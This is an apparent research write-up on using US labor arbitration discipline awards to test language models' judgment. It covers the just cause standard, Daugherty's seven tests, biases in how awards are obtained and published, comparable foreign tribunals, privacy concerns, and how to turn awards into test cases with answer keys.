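# Testing language models' judgment of workplace discipline against labor arbitration awards

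## What labor arbitrators decide in discipline cases

Labor arbitration is the private system that employers and unions in the United States and Canada use to settle disputes about their contracts. Many of these disputes are about discipline. An employer warns, suspends or fires a worker, the union objects, and a neutral arbitrator accepted by both sides decides whether the employer had good enough grounds. The arbitrator's written decision, called the award, usually sets out the facts, the arguments, the result and the reasons for it.

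Awards could also be used to test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Each award records an experienced adjudicator's judgment of how heavy a penalty a particular employee deserves for a particular offense, which no formula can determine. A researcher could give a model the same case and check whether it reaches the same decision. How useful the comparison is depends on exactly what the arbitrator was deciding, which is narrower than people outside the field might expect.

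### From discipline to award

Labor arbitration rests on the collective agreement, the contract in which an employer and a union set pay, hours and working conditions for a group of employees. These agreements covered nearly 16.3 million American workers in 2011, according to Bognanno, Booth and colleagues (2014) in *The Conventional Wisdom of Discharge Arbitration Outcomes and Remedies*. They cite a 1995 survey in which 92 percent of agreements let the employer discipline or discharge only for "cause" or "just cause", and they say arbitrators hear about 20,000 such disputes each year. St. Antoine (2005), in *The Common Law of the Workplace*, a treatise by members of the National Academy of Arbitrators, says most arbitrators read the standard into agreements that lack it.

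A case starts when the employer disciplines a worker. On behalf of the worker, now called the grievant, the union files a grievance, which is a formal complaint that the employer broke the agreement. Union and management representatives meet and try to settle the grievance. If they cannot, the union may take it to an arbitrator, whom the two sides choose directly or through a body such as the American Arbitration Association. At the hearing, each side calls witnesses, questions the other side's witnesses and submits documents, under looser rules of evidence than a court's. *Impact of Delay in Determining Back Pay* (Mittenthal, 2009) gives six to eighteen months as a common interval between a discharge and arbitration, and a fired grievant is off the payroll the whole time.

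The award binds both sides, and courts review it only narrowly. *Arbitral Discretion* (Dunsford, 1989) quotes the Supreme Court's 1987 rule that a court should not reject an award because the arbitrator misread the contract. Judges have not always followed this rule. In two cases Dunsford describes, arbitrators reduced discharges for drug offenses to suspensions, and a federal appeals court threw out both awards because it thought the contract could be read only one way. Still, a losing party has no ordinary appeal, and *The Law of Arbitration* quotes an appeals court that called the belief in one a "delusion".

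Arbitrators rely little on outside law. For *Is Labor Arbitration Lawless?*, Levinson, O'Connor and Skiba (2021) collected hundreds of awards from federal court cases filed between 2001 and 2011. The vast majority cited no statute, court decision, regulation or legal commentary. Just cause awards cited such sources more often than awards on other contract claims, but an arbitrator in a discipline case still works mainly from the contract, the evidence and the customs of the trade. Extensive knowledge of employment law would therefore probably help a model little in judging these cases.

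### Just cause and its three questions

Just cause is the contract standard that an employer's discipline must meet, and agreements rarely define it. According to St. Antoine, the employer must have a demonstrable reason related to the employee's ability, work or conduct, or to real business needs, and the penalty must also be just. In a 1947 award, the arbitrator Harry Platt gave an early general definition, which asked what reasonable people, mindful of the habits of industrial life and the community's sense of fair dealing, should have done. Four decades later, Dunsford thought this definition might be as good as any offered since.

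In *Working at the Margins of Just Cause*, Mittenthal and Vaughn (2006) divide the just cause standard into guilt and penalty. St. Antoine's treatise adds fair procedure as a separate requirement. Distinguishing all three helps when testing a language model's judgment.

Whether the employee did what the employer alleges is a question of fact, and often the hardest part of the hearing. Dunsford observes that the parties argue over whether the conduct happened, and rarely over whether that kind of conduct is an offense.

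Arbitrators consider whether the employer gave the employee due process, which means telling the employee of the charge, investigating it and listening to the answer before imposing discipline. Government employees have a constitutional right to some of these protections. In private companies, arbitrators have made them part of just cause, but they disagree about what should follow when an employer skips them. St. Antoine gives the example of a company that fired a worker on a supervisor's word that she had stolen money from his car, without asking for her side. The discharge lacks just cause. Yet if the company can prove the theft, most arbitrators would limit her remedy, perhaps to back pay without reinstatement, and some grant a remedy only if the procedural lapse did harm.

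Proportionality means that the penalty fits the offense, given the employee's record. A grievant who is guilty and was fairly investigated can still win on this point.

### Daugherty's Seven Tests

Carroll Daugherty, a labor economist and arbitrator, made the best-known attempt to turn just cause into a checklist. He attached seven questions to a 1964 award. The *Appendix to Arbitrator Daugherty's decision in Enterprise Wire Company* (Daugherty, 1966) reprinted them with explanatory notes. A "no" to any question normally means that the employer lacked just cause. In plain words, the questions are as follows.

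| | Question | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the employee know, or have warning, that this conduct could bring discipline? | Due process (notice) |
| 2 | Did the rule or order serve the orderly, efficient and safe running of the business, and ask only what the company could properly expect of the employee? | Reasonableness of the rule |
| 3 | Did the company try to find out whether the employee had really broken the rule before it punished anyone? | Due process (investigation) |
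| 4 | Was that investigation fair and objective? | Due process (investigation) |
| 5 | Did the manager who acted as judge obtain substantial evidence of guilt? | Proof |
| 6 | Does the company apply its rules and penalties evenly to everyone? | Equal treatment |
| 7 | Was the penalty in reasonable relation to the seriousness of the proven offense and to the employee's record? | Proportionality |

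The notes make the list much less strict. Some offenses, such as theft or coming to work drunk, are so plainly wrong that an employee needs no warning about them. If one answer is a weak "no" and the others are a strong "yes", the arbitrator may reduce the penalty without canceling it.

Only the seventh question deals with the size of the penalty. St. Antoine's treatise classes four of the seven as procedural, including the one on even-handedness. The fifth concerns the evidence the company's own investigator had, not whether the arbitrator, after hearing the witnesses, believes the grievant did it. Dunsford traces this to Daugherty's years on the National Railroad Adjustment Board, where referees heard no witnesses and could only review a file the railroad had compiled. Most other arbitrators hear the evidence afresh. Dunsford therefore considers the tests unsuitable outside the railroads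 and rejects Daugherty's claim that they merely described what arbitrators generally did already.

The 1964 case shows how far an outcome under the checklist can depart from the merits. The grievant was a machine operator who tapped metal tops onto fiber drums with a mallet. He had already received several oral warnings and two suspensions. His foreman noticed two tops damaged by hard blows, saw him kick a drum, fired him on the spot and later manhandled him in the office. Daugherty accepted that the man's record would otherwise have supported discharge, but reinstated him because nobody had investigated before the firing. He awarded no back pay, so the man in effect served a four-month suspension. Dunsford found the remedy incongruous, because if discipline without an investigation violates due process, the four-month suspension should not have stood either. If a model given the same facts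 answered "discharge," its answer would match Daugherty's view of what the conduct deserved but not his award.

Daugherty's list is still a standard part of arbitrator training, although Bognanno and colleagues found the full list applied in fewer than a tenth of the awards they read. The list is safer to treat as a set of topics that come up in discipline cases than as the rule arbitrators use to decide them.

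### What makes a penalty fit

Most arbitrators expect progressive discipline even when the agreement doesn't mention it. The employer starts with a warning, moves to a suspension if the offense recurs, and discharges the employee only when those have failed. Arbitrators reason that discipline is meant to correct employees, who can't respond to a correction they never received. Progressive discipline also helps employers. Mittenthal and Vaughn point out that a union struggles to argue that discharge is too harsh for a fourth or fifth offense when the employee has already been suspended and clearly told what would come next. Unions have responded by negotiating clauses that remove old discipline from the record, often after a year or two.

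Some offenses can justify discharge without earlier, lesser penalties. Arbitrators call them capital offenses, and St. Antoine lists theft, physical attacks, willful and serious safety breaches, gross insubordination and significant lawbreaking at work. Arbitrators still consider the circumstances. In one of the treatise's cases, a coffee shop fired an employee for taking a can of orange juice worth 58 cents. The arbitrator upheld the discharge because pilferage was a serious problem there and the shop consistently enforced a well-publicized zero-tolerance policy. In another, a supermarket fired an employee of seven years who had put the wrong price on a package of meat, received a warning, and soon did it again. The arbitrator found the discharge disproportionate because the sum was small, no customer had complained, and she had worked there a long time.

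Mitigating factors support a lighter penalty even when the offense is proved. They include long service, a good record, good faith, provocation and the absence of serious harm. Seriousness, willfulness, repetition and real damage support a heavier penalty. The treatise describes a new hire who was hazed by her foreman and a coworker until, on her third day, she pushed the coworker aside and walked out. The company fired her for assault, but the arbitrator reduced the penalty to a written warning because of the provocation.

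The weight each factor carries in practice is less certain than the lists suggest. Bognanno and colleagues examined 1,432 Minnesota discharge awards from 1982 to 2005 and found no significant relation between the grievant's years of service and the outcome. They could not control for earlier offenses or job performance, so the finding does not show that arbitrators ignore seniority, but it is a reason to doubt that seniority alone changes the outcome of many cases. Arbitrators also disagree about what to do with an employee who sobers up after the discharge. Some hold that later recovery cannot undo a discharge that was justified when it was made, but at least one reinstated the grievant as encouragement.

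A last-chance agreement removes most of these questions from the arbitrator's decision. The employer reinstates a fired employee, or holds off on firing one, and in return the employee, normally with the union, agrees that another offense will mean discharge. If the employee is then discharged under the agreement, the arbitrator usually decides only whether the employee committed the new offense, not whether discharge is too severe. In the Minnesota sample, arbitrators upheld 72 percent of discharges under such agreements, compared with 52 percent of discharges overall. A test case that omitted the agreement would make the arbitrator's decision seem too harsh.

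### Who must prove what

In most contract disputes the party that complains has to prove its claim, but in discipline cases the employer has to prove just cause, including that the level of discipline was appropriate. The grievant's side has to prove mitigating factors and defenses such as provocation or unequal treatment. When two witnesses are equally believable and there is no other evidence, the side with the burden of proof loses. St. Antoine describes an employee who claimed that a manager had threatened her with arrest unless she resigned. The manager denied it and no one else had been in the room, so she lost because she had to prove duress.

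Arbitrators differ on how much proof they require. St. Antoine reports that in ordinary cases most use the lowest standard, preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. Many require clear and convincing evidence, a distinctly higher standard, when the charge is a crime or something else that would ruin the employee's reputation outside the workplace. A shrinking minority require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, as criminal courts do, arguing that discharge is a kind of economic capital punishment. The usual reply is that a discipline case is a contract dispute and that arbitrators lack a court's means of finding the truth. In about three-quarters of the Minnesota awards, the arbitrator named no standard.

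### Reviewing a penalty that the employer chose

In a discipline case, the employer has already chosen a penalty and the union has challenged it as unjustified. The arbitrator can normally uphold, reduce or cancel the penalty, but not increase it. Bognanno and colleagues sort discharge awards into four outcomes: the discharge stands, or the grievant returns to work with no back pay, partial back pay or full back pay. Some contracts explicitly deny the arbitrator any authority to increase the discipline. The contract database Law Insider lists 22 agreements with such a clause under *Disciplinary Actions*.

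An arbitrator who thinks a three-day suspension is far too mild will still uphold it, so the result looks the same as one from an arbitrator who thinks three days is exactly right. An award can therefore be evidence that a penalty was too heavy, but it is rarely evidence that a penalty was too light.

Reduced penalties are also hard to use as a measure of severity, because the length of a suspension can partly reflect how long the parties took to get to a hearing. Cooper, Bognanno and Befort (2008), in *How and Why Labor Arbitrators Decide Discipline and Discharge Cases*, call an award a split decision if it finds just cause for some discipline, but less than the employer imposed. Suppose a discharge reaches the arbitrator after 18 months, and the arbitrator thinks the offense deserved a suspension of three months at most. Mittenthal and Vaughn describe two options and find neither satisfactory.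 A purist reinstates the grievant with 15 months' back pay, which gives a guilty employee a windfall. A pragmatist reinstates the grievant with no back pay, which turns a three-month offense into an 18-month suspension.

Some contracts also bar the arbitrator from modifying a discharge, so the grievant either stays fired or returns with full back pay. Mittenthal admits that under such clauses he has upheld discharges when he would otherwise have reinstated the employee without back pay, and has awarded full back pay when he would otherwise have awarded none. Other clauses forbid any review of the penalty once the employee's guilt is proved. St. Antoine describes an employee of 30 years who was fired for stealing a $5 box of soap. The arbitrator found him guilty and, under such a clause, had to uphold the discharge.

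Where the contract leaves the penalty open, arbitrators have held two views of their job. Whitley McCoy stated the deferential view in 1945. He argued that choosing the penalty is management's function, that equally reasonable people will weigh the same fact differently, and that an arbitrator should interfere only when management discriminates or acts unfairly or arbitrarily. He warned that unions would take every case to arbitration if arbitrators could substitute their own judgment for an honest employer's. Daugherty was strict about procedure but also leaned toward deference on penalties. His note on the seventh question considers a company that fires a long-serving employee with a spotless record for drunkenness on the job. He grants that everything depends on the circumstances, but he calls leniency the employer's prerogative and would not generally consider dismissal for a really serious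 first offense unreasonable.

The other view comes from Platt's reasonable person standard. The arbitrator asks directly whether the penalty was just, and can find that an honest employer chose the wrong one. Mittenthal and Vaughn report that almost all arbitrators have adopted this view, with the railroads as the main exception. They speculate that arbitrators saw sentencing as part of their role as judges, that the idea of corrective discipline led them to review penalties more closely, and that, as more people came to make a living from arbitration, split decisions appealed to those who hoped both sides would hire them again. Mittenthal and Vaughn think employers still have discretion to choose within a reasonable range of penalties, and that sympathy alone does not justify overriding that choice. But they concede that the outcome now often depends on the arbitrator's own values, which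 makes discharge awards less predictable.

Arbitrators can decide the same facts differently depending on which of the two views they hold. A deferential arbitrator may uphold a discharge despite thinking it harsh, while one who follows Platt would reduce it. A model's prompt therefore needs to specify which view to apply. Otherwise, a mismatch with the award may reflect a different view of the arbitrator's role rather than a different judgment of what the offense deserved.

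### The proposed test

In the final version of his tests, from 1972, Daugherty warned that no formula would let anyone feed the facts of a case into a "computer" and get the inevitably correct answer. "There is no substitute for sound human judgment," he wrote, in a passage that Dunsford reprints. The proposed study would test how closely a language model can approximate that judgment. A researcher gives the model the facts of a real case, the relevant contract terms, the just cause standard and the employer's penalty, but withholds the arbitrator's reasoning and result. The model decides whether the penalty stands and, if not, what should replace it. The researcher then compares that decision with the award.

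## Obtaining awards and knowing which ones are missing

Most awards are unavailable to a researcher who wants to run this test, because the employer and the union control who sees them. In the National Academy of Arbitrators' *Debating Controversial Issues* (2012), the arbitrator Mario Bognanno, one of the researchers behind the Minnesota studies, reminded colleagues that their professional code forbids publishing an award without the parties' consent. He asks for consent before the hearing, when nobody knows who will lose, and the parties still usually refuse. When the moderator polled the audience, a majority opposed any duty to permit publication.

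The awards that do become available have therefore passed through several filters, and each filter changes what a model's score would mean.

### Where to find awards

Commercial reporters are the traditional source of awards. The Bureau of National Affairs (BNA), now part of Bloomberg Law, and Commerce Clearing House (CCH), now part of Wolters Kluwer, print selected awards from across the country and sell access. Their editors choose from whatever arbitrators and agencies send in, which varies. In 2012 a CCH editor told Bognanno that submissions had fallen substantially over the past year, while BNA's manager thought they might have fallen slightly over six years. Subscription contracts for legal databases also commonly forbid bulk copying, so a researcher with university access may still not be allowed to run thousands of awards through a model.

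The agencies that supply arbitrators also hold awards, including many unpublished ones. The main national agencies are the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service (FMCS). Researchers need an agency's cooperation to see its files.

Court records are a third source of awards. For their study of how rarely arbitrators cite law, Levinson and colleagues took 602 labor awards from PACER, the electronic docket of the US federal courts. A party that asks a court to confirm or cancel an award files a copy, which anyone with an account can then read. The sample includes awards the parties had never agreed to publish, even handwritten ones from joint boards of union and employer representatives. Thirty research assistants worked on the project over five years. The sample overrepresents bitter disputes, since most of these awards reached court because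 one side would not accept the result, although nobody challenged the award in 258 of the 602 cases.

Finally, some states post awards, mostly from disputes with public employers. The Oregon Employment Relations Board lists awards in a table on its *Arbitrator awards* page and invites records requests for any that are missing. The Nebraska Department of Administrative Services posts only summaries, which are a poor basis for a test case because whoever wrote them knew the result and chose the facts with it in mind.

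### The Minnesota archive

The largest study of discipline awards described so far used Minnesota's public archive. The state's Bureau of Mediation Services keeps a roster of arbitrators, and since the early 1980s it has required them to file all their Minnesota awards, no matter who appointed them. The current rule, in the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Arbitrator Conduct and Standards*, dates from 2022 and requires electronic filing. Filed awards are public unless another law limits access. In the private sector, but not the public sector, either the employer or the union can keep an award out of the archive by asking. The bureau posted updated draft rules in April 2026, so anyone planning to collect awards should check the filing clause again.

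Cooper and colleagues built their sample from this archive. They took every award from 1982 to 2005 that the bureau's index listed under discipline, suspension or termination, and added some unindexed veterans' and teachers' cases that their assistants found in the files. They left out cases with several grievants because these were too complicated to code. Four law students read paper copies and recorded 36 items for each award, after the whole team had coded the same specimen awards and settled their differences. The sample contains 2,055 awards by 81 arbitrators. No editor selected them, and the researchers think they include nearly all the discipline awards issued in Minnesota in those years.

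They acknowledge that some arbitrators probably failed to file, and that arbitrators outside the roster, who seem to work mainly in the private sector, didn't have to. Public employers are therefore probably over-represented. Members of the National Academy of Arbitrators were about a third of the 81 arbitrators but decided 71 percent of the cases, so a model that did well on this sample would largely be agreeing with a couple of dozen experienced people in one state.

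The problem is worse for a researcher collecting Minnesota awards today because a grievance award is not public if the arbitrator rules for the employee and reverses all of the discipline, according to the Minnesota Bureau of Mediation Services' *Arbitration Awards*. The legal basis is a provision in the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Personnel Data* (2025) that covers only government employees. The state's 2006 list includes private-sector workers who won outright, such as a meat-packing employee fired for missing work after the company refused him time off for knee surgery. But most of the archive comes from public employers, so most of the complete employee victories are probably missing.

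The effect on a test could be large. Cooper and colleagues, who had the bureau's help with its files, found 441 complete union wins among their 2,055 awards. A program that upheld every penalty without reading the facts would match the arbitrator in 50 percent of that full sample. Without the 441 union wins, it would match in 63 percent. The test would also lose the cases in which the arbitrator found no cause for any discipline, so it could not detect a model that always finds the employee guilty of something.

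A very small set of recent police cases shows the same distortion. Law Enforcement Labor Services, a Minnesota police union, reported that the state's special panel of police arbitrators decided eight cases from 2021 to 2024. Employers won five, one ended in a reduced penalty, and officers won two outright. The two awards that officers won are not public, so someone reading only the public awards would see employers winning five cases out of six.

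Few new awards are posted, also. The Minnesota Bureau of Mediation Services (2026) lists 29 posted awards for January through August 2024, of which 11 concern discipline. Arbitrators upheld the penalty in three of the 11 and reduced it in the other eight, so no employee won completely. Only one of the 11 involved a private employer, a roofing company. The older sample averaged about 86 discipline awards a year, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the older one includes awards that the state would now withhold and perhaps others that it would not post. Still, at the 2024 pace a researcher would gain fewer than 20 cases a year, which is a serious limit for anyone who needs awards too recent to have been in a model's training data.

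### What the commercial reporters select

Publishers introduce a different bias. Stieber, Block and Corbitt (1984), in *How Representative Are Published Decisions*, compared 759 discharge awards that BNA and CCH published from 1979 to 1981 with 454 unpublished ones from Michigan. The unpublished awards were all the Michigan discharge awards the researchers could get from the AAA for 1979 and 1982 and from the FMCS for 1979.

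| Share of discharge awards | Unpublished, Michigan | BNA | CCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrator upheld the discharge | 44.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| Public employer | 41.0% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| Female grievant | 28.0% | 15.2% | 15.1% |
| Union represented by a lawyer | 26.6% | 48.5% | 51.4% |
| Employee fired for excessive absenteeism | 17.5% | 6.5% | 5.7% |
| Less common reasons, grouped together | 17.7% | 32.1% | 35.2% |

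Some of these differences could come from comparing Michigan with the whole country. That can't explain the 20-point gap between BNA and CCH, because both publishers drew on awards from across the country in the same years. The published awards combined had an upheld rate of 43 percent, close to the unpublished rate, but only because one publisher's rate was above the unpublished rate and the other's was below it.

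Both publishers denied that the outcome influenced their choices and said they looked for novel issues, clear reasoning, geographical spread and work by newer arbitrators, among other things. The parties' consent doesn't seem to explain the difference either, since Stieber and colleagues found no significant difference in outcomes between awards the parties released for publication and those they did not. When they controlled for the type of job, the sector, the use of lawyers and the most frequent arbitrators, outcomes in both publishers' awards still differed from those in unpublished awards. The editors' selection favored employers at BNA and unions at CCH, for reasons nobody has identified.

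The differences are larger for particular offenses. When the employer's reason was incompetence, negligence or poor performance, arbitrators upheld 84 percent of the discharges in BNA, 25 percent in CCH and 40 percent of the unpublished ones. Each figure is based on only 30 or 40 cases, but a researcher who relied on a single publisher could easily mistake its selection of awards for the way arbitrators treat incompetence.

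Consent affected which kinds of cases were published, if not the mix of winners. The FMCS treated a party's silence as permission to publish, while the AAA treated silence from a private-sector party as an objection and sent the publishers only the awards it was printing itself. As a result, about 85 percent of the published awards came from the FMCS, although the AAA had supplied most of the unpublished Michigan ones.

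These figures are more than forty years old and shouldn't be used to correct a modern sample, but they do show that a test built from commercial reporters could contain too many unusual disputes and too few ordinary ones. Absenteeism cases are the clearest example of the ordinary disputes that could be underrepresented. They usually depend on the employee's record and on whether the employer gave proper warnings, so they are a good test of whether a model understands progressive discipline.

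### Disputes that never produce an award

Even a complete archive would cover only a small part of workplace discipline. Employers and unions can settle a grievance at any of the meetings before arbitration. *Predictability of Arbitrators' Reliance on External Authority?* (Levinson, O'Hara O'Connor and Skiba, 2020) describes a typical procedure in which these meetings start with the employee's supervisor and end with the presidents of the union and the company. Many employers and unions also try mediation, in which a neutral person helps them reach their own agreement. The Minnesota Bureau of Mediation Services' *Overview* (2025) reports that the bureau resolves more than 80 percent of the grievances it mediates.

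Few misconduct complaints reach arbitration. Law Enforcement Labor Services counted 958 complaints in its own files from 2020 to 2024. Discipline followed in 508 of them, the officer resigned in 131, and six went to arbitration.

Settlement tends to remove the cases whose outcome both sides can predict. If the employer and the union both expect an arbitrator to cut a discharge to a suspension, they can agree on the suspension and save the cost of a hearing. The disputes that remain are more often ones on which informed people disagree. That makes the test hard and limits the score that even an excellent model could reach. The score is also weak evidence of how the model would handle simple cases, which make up most of the discipline that managers impose.

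Unions also filter out cases, because they have little reason to spend money on a grievance they expect to lose, though they may go ahead when a member's job is at stake. Many cases of serious, well-proven misconduct therefore never reach an arbitrator. A test based on awards would include few of these cases, which would show most clearly that a model is too lenient with everyone.

The opposite error, approving penalties that are too harsh, is also hard to catch because employers anticipate how arbitrators will rule. A company that expects to lose if it fires someone for a single late arrival will give a warning instead, and no dispute arises. Hundreds of real awards might therefore include no case extreme enough to reveal that a model would approve such a firing. For the same reason, the roughly even split between upheld and overturned penalties in Minnesota covers only decisions that somebody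 thought worth disputing, so it doesn't show that employers are wrong about half the time.

Awards about minor penalties are also scarce, because a written warning is rarely worth the cost of a hearing. Ten of the 11 discipline awards on Minnesota's 2024 list involved a discharge.

No sampling method can recover cases that left no record. But a researcher could write some easy cases, have several arbitrators confirm that the answers are obvious, and report the model's results on them separately. A model that failed the easy cases would be unfit for the work no matter how well it did on the awards.

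### Decisions from other legal systems

Some public tribunals publish many more discipline decisions than American arbitrators do, and access is often free, but the tribunals don't all decide the same question.

| Source | What the adjudicator decides | Power over the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US labor arbitration | Whether there was just cause, usually including whether the penalty was just | Can usually uphold, reduce or cancel it |
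| Canadian labor arbitration | Whether there was cause for discipline, whether the penalty was excessive, and what should replace it | Can usually substitute a lesser one |
| US Merit Systems Protection Board | Whether the agency proved its charges and chose a penalty within tolerable limits | Can reduce it, but with deference to the agency |
| Australian Fair Work Commission | Whether a dismissal was harsh, unjust or unreasonable | Can order reinstatement or limited compensation |
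| UK Employment Tribunals | Whether a reasonable employer could have dismissed the employee | Can order re-employment or compensation |

The British government has posted Employment Tribunal judgments online since 2017, and researchers have already used them to test how well models predict outcomes. In a misconduct case, the tribunal asks whether the employer honestly believed the employee was guilty, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. It then asks whether dismissal fell within the range of responses open to a reasonable employer. Judges must not substitute their own view of the right penalty, so a judge who would have given a final warning must still find the dismissal fair if another reasonable employer might have dismissed. "Fair" therefore means only that the penalty was within that range, much as under the deferential view of arbitration that Whitley McCoy set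 out in 1945. This makes the judgments a weak test of proportionality, but they could make a good test of due process because they examine the employer's investigation closely.

The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from US federal employees against serious discipline, such as removal or a suspension of more than 14 days. Its attraction is a written list of what should affect a penalty. In *Douglas v. Veterans Administration* (1981), the Board set out 12 considerations, now known as the Douglas factors:

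1. the seriousness of the offense, its relation to the employee's duties, and whether it was intentional or repeated
2. the employee's job level and type of work, including supervisory duties and contact with the public
3. the past disciplinary record
4. the past work record, including length of service and performance
5. the effect on the employee's ability to do the job and on supervisors' confidence
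6. consistency with penalties given to others for similar offenses
7. consistency with the agency's table of penalties, if it has one
8. the notoriety of the offense or its effect on the agency's reputation
9. how clearly the employee had been told of the rule
10. the potential for rehabilitation
11. mitigating circumstances, such as provocation, harassment or unusual job tensions
12. whether a lesser penalty would be enough to deter such conduct

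Most of these factors would be familiar to any labor arbitrator. The list could help a researcher label the facts of a case and check which ones a model took into account. The Board's outcomes are less useful than its reasoning. When the Board sustains all the charges, it asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and stayed within tolerable limits of reasonableness. If it finds the penalty too heavy, it generally reduces it to the most severe reasonable penalty. An arbitrator looking for a just penalty might well choose a lighter one.

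Australia's Fair Work Commission comes closer to an arbitrator's independent judgment. It decides for itself whether the misconduct happened, and it can find a dismissal harsh as out of proportion to the offense, even when the employer had a valid reason. By statute, it must also consider whether the employee was told the reason and had a chance to respond. But its unfair-dismissal decisions cover only people who lost their jobs, and the remedy for a successful employee is reinstatement or compensation, so the Commission may never say what lesser penalty would have been right.

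Canadian labor awards are the best substitute. Arbitrators there commonly answer the three questions in the table, which come from a 1977 British Columbia decision, *Wm. Scott & Co.* They state separately whether the employee deserved discipline, whether the employer went too far, and what the penalty should have been, and a test of a model's judgment needs all three answers. Some provinces also avoid the consent problem. The Alberta arbitrator Andrew Sims explained in the academy's 2012 debate that arbitrators in his province must submit their awards to the labor department, which passes them to electronic publishers. Cases that settle are still missing, and Canadian statutes and customs differ in places from American ones. For testing judgments of proportionality, though, a few hundred Canadian awards would probably be more useful than several thousand UK judgments.

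### Copyright, privacy and bulk copying

Permission to read an award doesn't always include permission to republish it. US law gives no copyright to what federal employees write as part of their jobs, so anyone can copy Merit Systems Protection Board decisions. Labor arbitrators are usually private authors, so their awards may be under copyright even when a state has made them public documents. Publishers can also claim rights in the summaries and headnotes they add. It is safest to restate the facts in new words, which a test case requires anyway, and to release a list of case numbers instead of the awards.

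Free databases can also have strict limits. CanLII, the legal database funded by Canada's law societies, forbids bulk downloading in its terms of use, and in 2024 it sued Caseway AI for allegedly copying its collection. A researcher who wants thousands of Canadian awards should ask for a license before writing code to collect them.

Privacy is the harder problem, because discipline awards can describe a named person's addiction or mental illness, or an accusation that the arbitrator rejected. Sims warned that employers now search for job applicants online and that an old award can keep affecting someone's career. He also described employers searching awards and labor board records to work out which employees supported the union. Bognanno dealt with the privacy problem by removing names, and he usually refers to grievants by their initials.

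Using initials is not enough to protect grievants in a public test set, because the employer, town, date and an unusual incident can together identify a person as surely as a name. A researcher can change or remove details that had no bearing on the decision, but must keep length of service, the disciplinary record and the nature of the job, since the penalty depends on them. If those facts alone would identify the grievant, the case should go in a restricted set or be left out. The awards that Minnesota withholds need particular care because they concern employees whose discipline an arbitrator completely reversed. To include them, a researcher would need to ask unions and grievants for consent, one case at a time.

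## Turning an award into a test case

An arbitrator writes an award to tell the result to two parties who already know the dispute. In a test case, the researcher must explain the dispute to the model without revealing the result, and so divides each award into a part that the model reads and a part that serves as the answer key. This takes more judgment than it might seem to, and a careless division can make a model look better or worse than it is.

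### What goes into the case

The model needs the facts the arbitrator had. These include what the employee did, the employee's job and length of service, any earlier discipline and its dates, what the employer did before imposing the penalty, and how it treated other employees who did the same thing.

Disputed facts are harder to handle. If the case gives both witnesses' accounts, the model has to decide from a summary who was telling the truth, without the cross-examination that the arbitrator heard. If the case gives the arbitrator's finding instead, it no longer tests the model's judgment of guilt. The finding is better for testing proportionality, because otherwise a mistake about who was lying would look like a mistake about what punishment the offense deserved. Either way, the case needs careful wording, because an arbitrator's account of the facts can contain clues to the result, a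 problem called outcome leakage.

The test case should quote contract language word for word, because small differences change what the arbitrator may do. Mittenthal and Vaughn give the example of lists that fix a penalty for each offense. If the union agreed to the list, the arbitrator has to accept the listed penalty once the employee's guilt is proved, but if the employer wrote the list alone, the arbitrator can still find the penalty too harsh. Even a negotiated clause leaves room for argument if it says only that certain offenses "will subject employees to discharge." A summary such as "a rule requiring discharge" would omit both the exact wording and whether the union agreed to it.

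Some contracts and company programs leave the arbitrator almost nothing to judge. Under a no-fault attendance plan, an employee collects a point for each absence, whatever the reason, and a set number of points brings a set penalty. The arbitrator then decides only whether the employee was absent and whether the plan excuses that kind of absence. Mittenthal and Vaughn doubt that such plans are consistent with just cause. A researcher should leave these cases out or report them separately, because a model could get them right just by counting points.

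The test case also needs both sides' arguments, since an arbitrator mostly answers the points that the parties raise. According to Mittenthal and Vaughn, the parties rarely present evidence of how the employer disciplined other employees unless the union claims unequal treatment. If an award doesn't mention co-workers, probably nobody raised the subject. The test case should then state that neither side offered such evidence, or the model may answer as if the employer treated everyone alike.

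The final details are the penalty, the date it took effect and the time that passed before the award. A model can't give a sensible answer about back pay without knowing the elapsed time.

### Three questions with different answers

Once the case is written, the researcher could ask the model what this arbitrator decided, whether the employer had just cause, or what penalty the model itself would set. Each question has a different answer in Daugherty's 1964 case about the operator who damaged fiber drums.

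| Question | Answer in the drum case | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| What did this arbitrator decide? | Reinstatement without back pay | Predicting one person's decision |
| Did the employer have just cause for the discharge? | No, because nobody investigated first | Applying the contract standard |
| What penalty would you set? | Perhaps discharge, which Daugherty thought the man's record would otherwise have supported | Judging what the conduct deserved |

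The first question is the easiest to score, because every award contains the answer. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (Xie, Steffek and colleagues, 2024) used this format for British employment cases and asked models for the most likely outcome. But a model can predict well for reasons that have little to do with judgment. It may rely on an arbitrator's habits, or on the fact that about half of discharges stand. If the arbitrator made a mistake, the model has to predict that mistake to be scored as correct.

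The question about just cause is closer to the test's purpose, but it is ambiguous. In a split decision, the employer had just cause for lesser discipline but not for discharge, so both "yes" and "no" are defensible answers. The researcher should ask about discharge and lesser discipline separately.

An award often lacks the information needed to answer the third question. When an arbitrator upholds a discharge, the award shows only that the arbitrator found it acceptable, not necessarily that they would have chosen it. When an arbitrator reduces a discharge, they may order "a suspension" without giving its length. A proper answer key for this question would require several arbitrators to read the same test case and each set a penalty. That would be expensive, but they could also say that the employer had been too lenient, which arbitrators almost never do in an award.

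For a test that relies on awards alone, the just cause question is the best of the three. It should ask what a reasonable arbitrator would decide, rather than what the model thinks is fair. Mittenthal and Vaughn point out that the parties want the arbitrator to set aside personal leanings about what is reasonable, and a model should get the same instruction. The question should also specify whether the reasonable arbitrator defers to the employer's choice of penalty.

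### The four-outcome scale

The simplest answer key for discharge cases is the scale that Bognanno and colleagues used for their 1,432 Minnesota awards.

| Code | Outcome | Awards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discharge upheld | 750 | 52.4% |
| 2 | Reinstated without back pay | 249 | 17.4% |
| 3 | Reinstated with partial back pay | 149 | 10.4% |
| 4 | Reinstated with full back pay | 284 | 19.8% |

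Coders can usually find these outcomes on an award's last page, so the scale is quick to apply. Arbitrators commonly subtract what the grievant earned elsewhere in the meantime, so "full" back pay is often less than the lost wages. Of the 432 Minnesota awards that granted back pay, 204 mentioned a reduction for such earnings or for failing to look for work. Coders should still record those awards as full back pay if the arbitrator imposed no penalty.

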